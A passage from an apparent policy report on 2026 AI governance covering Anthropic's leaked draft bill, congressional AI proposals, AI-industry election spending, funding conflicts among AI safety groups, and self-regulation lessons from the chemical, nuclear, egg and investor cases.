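Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published ideas written as a bill. He said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas, such as Amodei's proposals for slowing down, were too new. In his response, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but worried that lawmakers would use this one as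 a template. A company that starts negotiating from a compromise will probably end up with an even weaker bill.

By 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone further than it was supposed to (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*). Advocates had therefore changed a powerful company's lobbying position within four days, but they could do so only because somebody leaked the document. Before the leak, a few congressional offices had been reading demands much more cautious than those in Amodei's public essays.

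### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals of their own, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Beyond that they differ a good deal:

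| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

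Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need permission before it could sell a finished model. Under a power to block, officials have to notice the danger and object in time. However, requiring permission means that a slow or understaffed regulator could hold up harmless models as well.

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators resemble the METR staff who moved into Anthropic's offices in October, except that government evaluators wouldn't need the company's goodwill to stay. Its limits on growth would also address the collective action problem by slowing every developer at once. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, whereas a willing company could adopt many of them in a week. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would begin around July 2028. According to an OpenAI forecast that Paul Christiano cited when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, AI might be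 able to automate AI research before then.

The political outlook for the three bills is mixed. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. But Trump can veto any of them, and he wants a law that overrides state laws, which none of the bills would do.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and campaigners also tried to influence who was elected to Congress. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are political groups that can spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates if they act independently of the candidates.

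Two networks dominated the federal races. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook, and Public First wants stronger safeguards. Molly White, a technology writer, tracks their spending in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Citation Needed's *Public First*:

| | Leading the Future | Public First, to late October |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million together | An affiliated nonprofit that Anthropic helps fund; Anthropic employees, $3.2 million |
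| Spending on federal races | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |
| Number of races | 50 | 14 |
| Biggest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Both networks say they have raised far more than this. Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed over $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First's nonprofit claimed over $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Some of that money pays for things other than elections. Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

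The networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran in June's Democratic primary for a New York House seat. Pro-safety groups spent a total of $19 million to help him, and their opponents spent $8 million to stop him, according to Fortune (2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that he came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated a co-author of the RAISE Act, but the candidate who beat him was not an opponent of regulation. Public First spent more than half of its money on Bores's losing campaign.

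The race might have more effect on legislators who weren't in it. Anyone thinking of sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act has now seen an industry network spend $8 million against one of the act's authors, and supporters of AI safety spend more than twice as much to defend that candidate. It's hard to say whether the opposition will discourage potential sponsors more than the support encourages them.

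After the primaries, AI groups mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", won the race.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, who lost his seat to Manny Rutinel. It also spent $960,000 to help an Alabama Republican in his primary, but he lost the general election. In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

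It is hard to tell from these results whether the money worked. White explains that industry groups often give relatively small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, both to earn their loyalty and to improve the groups' records. A high win rate may therefore reflect good guesses about who would win anyway. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, but Republicans had a bad election generally, and some of those candidates might have lost by more without the help.

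Election spending can also influence lawmakers by scaring them. Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that spent heavily in 2024 and gained influence in Congress partly because lawmakers feared it. In 2026 crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in the Ohio Senate race, but he won. White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to be scared. If they draw the same conclusion about AI money, voting for regulation will look safer, which could help advocates more than winning any single seat. Even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

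Public anger at the industry also helps advocates, though less than it might seem. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed having a data center in their area, mostly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. A legislator could satisfy these voters by restricting construction, without addressing engineered viruses or loss of control.

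Meta has concentrated its political spending on the states. By February 2026 it had put $45 million into a super PAC that fights state AI bills and was putting $65 million into two more, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The $110 million total is more than all AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races. This is probably sensible for a company that wants fewer rules, because California and New York have passed AI safety laws while Congress is still discussing them. Advocates who put most of their money into federal races could be badly outspent in the states, where they have had the most success.

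## How independent are advocacy groups from the companies and their wealth?

Advocates who want to match Meta's spending on state politics need rich donors. But some of the richest people who worry about AI own shares in the companies that build it, or have given such shares to charity. A group funded by that wealth can therefore depend on the success of a company it criticizes.

### A handful of donors

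The biggest private donors to AI safety are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has given away more than $5 billion, much of it for global health, but has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. It relies on Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker the couple co-founded (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), to investigate projects and recommend grants. Good Ventures supplies most of the money.

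| Source of money | Origin of the wealth | Examples of gifts | Tie to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, through Coefficient | Facebook | About $50 million for technical AI safety research in 2024 | Founders invested early in Anthropic |
| Jaan Tallinn, partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Skype | About $34 million through the fund in 2025, mostly for AI safety | Led Anthropic's first big funding round, in 2021 |
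| Future of Life Institute | Cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, worth about $665 million in 2021 | Research grants and its own campaigns | Tallinn co-founded it |
| Audacious Project | Wealthy donors who pool their gifts | $17 million to METR in 2024 | Varies by donor |
| Anthropic | Its own funds | $20 million to Public First Action in 2026 | Is one |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its 26% of OpenAI | $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits in December 2025 | Appoints OpenAI's directors |

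The 2024 figure for Good Ventures comes from Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, an unofficial reference page. In November 2025, Coefficient made a single grant nearly as large, giving $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep misbehaving AI under control (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). OpenAI later brought Redwood in to analyze the Hugging Face incident. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that such expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support."

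Coefficient knows that the field depends too much on it. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder), Coefficient wrote in October 2025 that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports some progress, with more than $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures. But that total covers every cause, including global health, which has attracted much of the outside money.

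When Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, its charitable Future Fund left many groups without grants they had been counting on. Good Ventures' money is much safer, but a group that Coefficient turns down has few other funders to ask.

### How a donor's shares create a conflict

Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic, and Moskovitz became a nonvoting observer on its board. In early 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from it, according to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

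According to Longterm Wiki, the stake was worth $500 million when they moved it. Kevin Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claimed in a social media post that Good Ventures' foundation holds the stake, that its value had grown to more than $7.7 billion, and that it made up most of the foundation's portfolio. Nobody has publicly confirmed this, but the size is plausible. A funding round in March 2025 valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and at that price a $500 million stake would be about 0.8% of the company. Anthropic has issued many new shares since then, diluting earlier holders. Even if this had halved the stake to 0.4%, it would have been worth about $7 billion at the closing price on 30 November 2026.

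The couple removed their own financial interest by giving the shares away, but they may have passed the conflict of interest on to the groups they fund. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which is $25 million on a $500 million stake and $385 million on a $7.7 billion stake. If Bass is right about who holds the shares, Anthropic's success has made far more money available to the groups that watch Anthropic.

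Suppose an evaluator receives 1% of the foundation's $385 million yearly payout, or $3.85 million, and publishes a report so damaging that Anthropic's shares fall by 10%. The payout falls by $38.5 million, and if the foundation cuts every grant equally, the evaluator loses $385,000 a year. That would hurt, but few reports would lower the share price nearly that much. The evaluator would lose ten times as much if the foundation took offense and didn't renew the grant, so the people who decide on grants matter more to its independence than the share price does.

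Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list their close friends, romantic partners, former employers and financial interests where these might overlap with their work. The legal team can then bring in an independent reviewer or take the person off the case. Staff also may not trade shares on a restricted list. These rules are sensible, but they don't cover the shareholdings of the donors whose money the staff help give away.

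The personal ties are also close. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

Other charities are in the same position as Good Ventures. When FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares, the Ford Foundation bought $5 million worth, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Those are tiny sums for such institutions. The OpenAI Foundation has a much bigger conflict, because nearly all its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Its own safety committee could order a long delay to a model, and that delay could shrink the foundation's budget for medical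 research.

### The money from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer estimated in March 2026 that this would come to $37.8 billion. At the share price on 30 November, 80% would be about $140 billion, though the pledge isn't binding and the price could fall.

Employees have pledged large sums too. Anthropic used to add three shares for every share an employee gave to charity, on up to half of the employee's equity. It now adds one, on up to a quarter. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Pre-IPO DAF Transfers* gives a rough, unofficial estimate that employees have already put $20–40 billion into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the recipients later. The funds have no minimum payout, so the money could stay there for years.

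Donor-advised funds can also hide the source of a gift, because donors may ask the fund not to name them. An evaluator that refuses money from Anthropic's staff could therefore receive some without knowing it.

Anthropic itself proposed in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) to commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. That stake would have been worth about $90 billion on 30 November, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving, but not for grants to groups that study or criticize it. The fund would be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so its grants would be company money. In late October Anthropic still hadn't decided who would receive the money or how it would govern the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes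 Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

OpenAI's wealth will pay for grants too. The OpenAI Foundation said in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against the harm AI could do. It has hired a senior staff member from Coefficient, which funds the same kind of work. The Foundation's first big round of grants went to community nonprofits, the kind of group that had organized against OpenAI's restructuring earlier that year. A group that hopes for a second grant has a reason to be careful about what it says about OpenAI, even if the Foundation wasn't trying to buy its silence.

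Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the two companies' listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give nearly $40 billion. Most of it will probably go to causes other than AI safety, such as global health, but even 1% would give the field almost $400 million a year, about eight times what Open Philanthropy committed to technical safety research in 2024. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that nonprofits are already preparing to expand.

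Stan (2026) warns in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations." If AI shares crashed, evaluators could lose much of their funding just as companies under financial pressure were cutting their own safety work.

### Are these groups allies of Anthropic?

Critics argue that much of the alarm about AI comes from a network with a stake in Anthropic. Crozier (2026) made this case in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the conservative Washington Examiner. Bass goes further, arguing that Anthropic's rising shares fund groups and journalists who frighten the public, that this fear creates demand for regulation, and that evaluators with the same backers, such as METR, are ready to do the regulating. He argues that METR can't afford to let Anthropic fail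 and is in effect "on Anthropic's payroll."

Anthropic's staff and the people who scrutinize the company often belong to the same social circle. Many come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined, according to Transformer.

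But the charge about the payroll is wrong. METR told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that it has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Bass also gets the order of events backward, since Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed. Moskovitz and Tuna invested in Anthropic partly because they were already worried. (Berger, for his part, told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation.")

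Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient of the opposite bias, saying it won't fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. As a rejected applicant, she isn't neutral, and Coefficient may simply doubt that protests work. Still, her complaint points to a more realistic danger than Bass's does, because donors can change a field without corrupting anyone in it. Suppose five groups want to halt AI development and five want better testing, each with $2 million a year. New donors from the industry, who mostly think their companies should continue, give $30 million to the groups that want testing. The share of the field's money held by groups that want a halt falls from half to a fifth, although nobody has changed an opinion or hidden a result.

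Karnofsky has argued for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down", and has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might review its work. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but it may not exclude nonprofits that receive grants from employees, because a grant is not a share in the company.

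Other nonprofits' funding rules vary. As of March 2026, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refused money from frontier developers and their employees. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepted money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on gifts from employees of those companies.

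Public criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that advocacy groups are independent of it, since a public relations campaign would be unlikely to fund such criticism. Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, attacked Anthropic's draft bill, and METR criticized the company's risk reports. Moskovitz himself said on the day of the listing that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing." *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters that day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company "most likely" to get everyone killed.

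On the other side, OpenAI's president and his wife gave directly to Leading the Future, while money from Anthropic's shares would reach most safety groups only through a foundation and a grantmaker. Anyone who distrusts this indirect funding should distrust direct gifts even more. By the same standard, Public First is not independent of Anthropic, which funded it directly.

### How to look for bias

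To test whether a source of funding biases advocacy groups, researchers can compare how groups with and without it treat similar conduct at different companies. This is a better test than counting how often a group criticizes Anthropic, because a group can criticize the company often and still treat it leniently.

Suppose researchers collect 20 comparable lapses at OpenAI and 20 at Anthropic. Groups that Good Ventures funds publicly criticize 14 of OpenAI's and 7 of Anthropic's, which looks like favoritism. If groups without that funding criticize 13 and 7, the funding probably doesn't explain the gap, and Anthropic's lapses may have been less serious or harder to notice. If the unfunded groups criticize 13 and 12, favoritism becomes a more likely explanation.

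No comparison like this seems to exist for AI, so people tend to argue from single examples. One example, Anthropic's first place in the Future of Life Institute's index, could wrongly suggest either bias or independence. Tallinn's ties to both the institute and Anthropic look suspicious, but outside experts chose the grades, and SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first using a different method. Anthropic may just have the best policies of a weak group. The institute could test for bias by removing company names from the evidence it gives the experts, although they would still recognize some of the documents.

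Funders hold the most useful evidence. A list of rejected and discontinued grants, with reasons, would show whether groups tend to lose funding after criticizing Anthropic. Researchers could also check whether grantees softened their criticism of Anthropic after early 2025, when the stake moved into a nonprofit and began its steepest rise. They would have to allow for changes in Anthropic's behavior over the same period.

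### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also pressure critics they do not fund. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. The recipients included Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose founder, Tyler Whitmer, had helped organize the open letter against OpenAI's restructuring.

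A sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena for Encode to Nathan Calvin's home in August, while California's legislature was still debating SB 53, which Encode supported. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief on Musk's side. He said OpenAI had good reason to ask who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk.

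OpenAI was entitled to ask about Musk, a competitor who had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But Encode and the Midas Project said he had never funded them, and the messages OpenAI requested about a state bill had little to do with a dispute over its restructuring. Encode objected to the subpoena and kept its documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never followed up. If OpenAI badly needed the material, it could have asked the court to enforce the subpoena. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great."

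The nonprofits had to spend time and legal fees responding to the subpoenas, even where they handed over nothing. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said insurers then refused to cover his group against lawsuits over what it published. A watchdog without such insurance has to worry that one lost case could close it. Despite the pressure, Encode kept working on SB 53, and the Midas Project later accused OpenAI of violating it. It's harder to know whether the pressure discouraged others from starting similar groups.

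### Which safeguards help most?

If nonprofits had already published their large donors, OpenAI would have had less excuse to demand the information. American charities generally don't have to name their donors to the public. Small donors have good reasons to want privacy, but a group could publish every gift above, say, $50,000 and leave them out. Publishing a conflict doesn't remove it, though, and the main alternatives each leave something unsolved:

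| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Many small donors | No single donor can close the group | Raising the money is slow and expensive |
| Multi-year grants | A donor can't quickly punish a harsh report | The pressure returns as renewal approaches |
| A cap on each donor's share of the budget | Limits dependence on one donor | Several donors may have the same conflict |
| Recusal | Keeps conflicted staff out of a decision | The donor's own shares |
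| Limits on shareholdings | Separates grant budgets from a company's share price | Personal ties and shared beliefs |

Small donations are a better source of funding for campaigners than for evaluators. Replacing a $4 million annual grant with $50 gifts would take 80,000 donors a year. A protest group might eventually find that many, but few members of the public will pay for technical reviews of a company's internal monitoring.

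GiveWell limits support from Coefficient and Good Ventures to 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell 2017). An evaluator with the same rule and a $20 million budget could take at most $4 million from each donor, so it would need at least five. But if all five had made their money from Anthropic shares, a crash in the share price would hurt them all at once, and they might all dislike the same report. The cap should therefore treat everyone with a large interest in the same company as one donor.

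If Good Ventures does hold the Anthropic shares, it could do the most for its grantees' independence by selling them, which became much easier once Anthropic was listed. It would give up any further gains and some of the future grants they would fund, but its grantees would no longer have to explain why their main funder would have less money if Anthropic's share price fell. Selling gradually on a published schedule would also protect the foundation from suspicion that it was trading on what its grantees had learned inside the company.

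Anthropic wants its trustees to be "financially disinterested", and the same standard makes sense for a foundation that pays for the company's outside reviewers. The standard matters more for an evaluator that sees confidential evidence and asks the public to trust its conclusions than for a protest group, whose arguments anyone can check.

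## What happened when other industries faced the same choice?

Trusts, safety committees and resident evaluators are too new at AI companies for anyone to know how well they work. Other industries have used similar arrangements for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### The chemical industry polices itself

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, including the careful companies. In 1989 the American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

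The code required companies to act but set no targets. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each decided how much and how fast, so in principle a company could comply by using less office paper. Members also graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had expelled no members for ignoring the code.

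King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants had to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they calculated how each plant compared with others of its size in the same part of the industry:

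relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A company improved relative to its peers if this figure fell from one year to the next. Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and then improved more slowly. In absolute terms, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the program began, while members' rose by less than 2.

King and Lenox suggest that membership may have made it harder for outsiders to tell bad companies from good ones. They are cautious about concluding that members did worse. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at changes within each company, partly because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. But none of the tests showed that the program had sped up its members' progress.

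Later research using data up to 2001 again found that membership increased pollution, but also that it made accidents less likely. Companies may have followed the code most closely where they had the most to lose, since an explosion wrecks the company's own plant while pollution mostly harms other people. A voluntary AI code might likewise do more to prevent outages and embarrassing leaks than to protect the public from an engineered virus.

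King and Lenox hoped that outside checks would help the program succeed, and the association made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

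One likely reason is that auditors can check whether a company follows a code, but their checks don't make the code more demanding. Auditors of AI safety frameworks would have the same problem, because the frameworks rarely define how much risk is acceptable.

### Why nuclear operators did better

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within nine months American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for oil companies after the 2010 spill, described how it worked at that time:

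| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO around 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 160 companies | All 26 nuclear utilities |
| Who checked | Each company checked itself | Teams of about 20, partly from other utilities |
| How often | Every year | Every two years at each site |
| Pressure on poor performers | Gentle persuasion | Peers, insurance premiums and a regulator |

An INPO inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the site. About a third of the inspectors came from other utilities just for that visit, so they knew the work and could take good ideas back to their own companies. INPO paid its own staff industry salaries, which helped it hire people as expert as the people they inspected.

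The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. A chief executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 meant a shutdown.

The utilities' mutual insurance company charged less to insure sites that INPO rated well, and would probably have dropped a utility that left INPO. As the blogger Devanney points out, federal law also made reactor owners in effect insure each other. Each utility therefore had a financial reason to care whether other utilities' plants were safe.

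The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could force a plant to close if its owner ignored INPO. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The company responded poorly, so INPO kept pressing, and its concerns prompted the commission to order a shutdown. A panel that INPO convened then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

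In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies, without the regulator's help, to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. An industry body can therefore sometimes secure an expensive delay, and these delays are a close parallel to holding back an AI model.

James Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run INPO, summarized its results in a 2015 talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*. He reported that plants went from producing 63% of their possible output to 92%, and from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year to almost none. Radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

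These improvements are much larger than anything Responsible Care achieved, but it's harder to tell what caused them. Every utility joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. Government rules also tightened after the accident, and operators gained experience. INPO's inspections missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid.

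Safety also paid for itself at nuclear utilities, which it may not do for AI developers. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO executive who said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Preventing shutdowns also lets a utility sell more electricity, whereas delaying a model usually reduces an AI developer's sales.

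Ellis gave other reasons why INPO is hard to copy. Utilities mostly served separate regions, used almost identical technology and had few secrets to protect. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn a lot that Anthropic wanted to hide. Evaluators such as METR can partly replace rival inspectors, though even METR has had to accept redactions. The Oil & Gas Journal raised the same worry about secrets in the oil industry, and noted that antitrust law constrains oil companies more than it constrains regulated utilities.

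An industry safety body may do harm if it also lobbies. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while fighting regulation that would have cost its members money. Industry representatives told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The government based its own rules on those standards, so its rules were weak too. The nuclear industry's safety body, INPO, stays out of advocacy, and AI developers would do well to keep any similar body separate from their lobbyists.

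Even in the nuclear industry, INPO's future is uncertain. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal program for new reactors belongs to INPO's program for suppliers. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that include fewer government inspections. But self-regulation may work partly because of government oversight, so reducing that oversight could weaken it.

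### Promises of cage-free eggs

Animal charities have run one of the best-documented pressure campaigns against companies, asking food businesses to stop buying eggs from caged hens and threatening those that refused with protests and bad publicity. After McDonald's agreed in 2015, hundreds of American companies followed within about two years, many promising to finish the switch by 2025. Charities have collected more than 2,000 such promises worldwide.

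The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal charities that tracks these promises, found in 2024 that companies had kept about nine in ten of those already due. That is a very good record for voluntary promises, but the figure somewhat overstates it because it relies heavily on companies' own reports and counts a small restaurant chain the same as a large supermarket. Many of the biggest American promises were not yet due. McDonald's finished its American switch almost two years early, but the supermarket chain Kroger replaced its promise of 100% by 2025 with a goal of about 70% by 2030.

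Counting hens avoids some of these problems. Cage-free hens made up less than a tenth of the American egg-laying flock in 2015 and about 40% in 2024. Meeting every American promise would have required a cage-free share of roughly 70%. Some of the increase came from laws in about ten states that restrict cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens. Campaigners also pushed for many of those laws, so it's hard to separate what they achieved through companies from what they achieved through governments.

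In 2019 Saulius Šimčikas of the research organization Rethink Priorities estimated that corporate campaigns for hens and for chickens raised for meat had affected 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar. Such estimates multiply the number of birds that companies' promises cover by the share of promises that companies will keep and by the number of years the change lasts because of the campaign, then divide by the campaign's cost.

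Estimates of how many hens a campaign helps per dollar depend heavily on guesses about how many promises companies keep and how soon they would have changed anyway. Suppose a $1 million campaign wins promises covering 10 million hens. If companies keep 60% of the promises and the campaign brings the change forward by 10 years, it affects 60 hen-years per dollar. If they keep 30% and would have changed five years later anyway, the figure falls to 15. The estimate also doesn't measure how much each bird's life improves. Coefficient Giving has funded both the researchers and the campaigners, so the two groups aren't entirely separate.

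Still, the campaigns show that outside groups can get many companies to adopt a policy, and that most will carry it out if it's cheap and the public can check whether they have. A 2015 American research project found that cage-free eggs cost about 36% more to produce. If eggs make up 1% of a supermarket's costs, switching all of them raises its total costs by only about 0.4%, some of which it can pass on to customers. Even modest bad publicity could therefore make the promise worthwhile.

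For AI, the closest equivalents are publishing a safety report or paying for outside testing. The campaigns are much weaker evidence about whether pressure could make a developer hold back a finished model for months. Food companies also had up to ten years to keep their promises, and most current AI models will be obsolete long before then.

### When shareholders ask for change

Investors can press a company privately, without a campaign. In *Active Ownership* (2015), Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied 2,152 attempts by one large investor to change the environmental, social or governance practices of 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The investor succeeded in 18% of them, after about a year and a half on average. Attempts were more likely to succeed if the company cared about its reputation, which agrees with Baron's advice to activists about choosing targets.

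Companies' shares outperformed by about 7% in the year after a successful attempt and showed no unusual return after a failed one. This pattern makes the study a poor guide to expensive safeguards, because the investor may have succeeded mainly where it asked for changes that were good for business anyway, or where managers were already improving. The investor also judged success by its own goals, so the 18% doesn't measure how many companies kept the new practice when it became costly.

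The most famous recent shareholder victory came in 2021, when Engine No. 1, a small investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three of the company's twelve board seats. It argued that Exxon was wasting money and had no good plan for a world that used less oil. Exxon had lost more than $22 billion the year before, and Engine No. 1 was able to win because much larger investors, such as BlackRock and Vanguard, backed at least some of its candidates.

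Exxon's policies changed somewhat. In January 2022 it said it aimed to reach net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, and it later raised its planned spending on low-carbon projects. But the 2050 goal excluded emissions from customers burning its fuel, which make up most of the total. Oil prices rose sharply in 2022, and in 2023 Exxon agreed to buy the oil producer Pioneer Natural Resources for about $60 billion. In 2024 it sued two investors that had asked it to cut emissions faster. Three new directors may have made Exxon more careful with its spending, but they didn't get it to move away from oil.

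This kind of victory is almost impossible at the leading AI developers, where founders, a trust or a nonprofit control the board. Investors can still ask questions in private, and business partners such as Amazon and Microsoft have more leverage than most, but none of them can credibly threaten to replace the board, and they may also want faster releases.

### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

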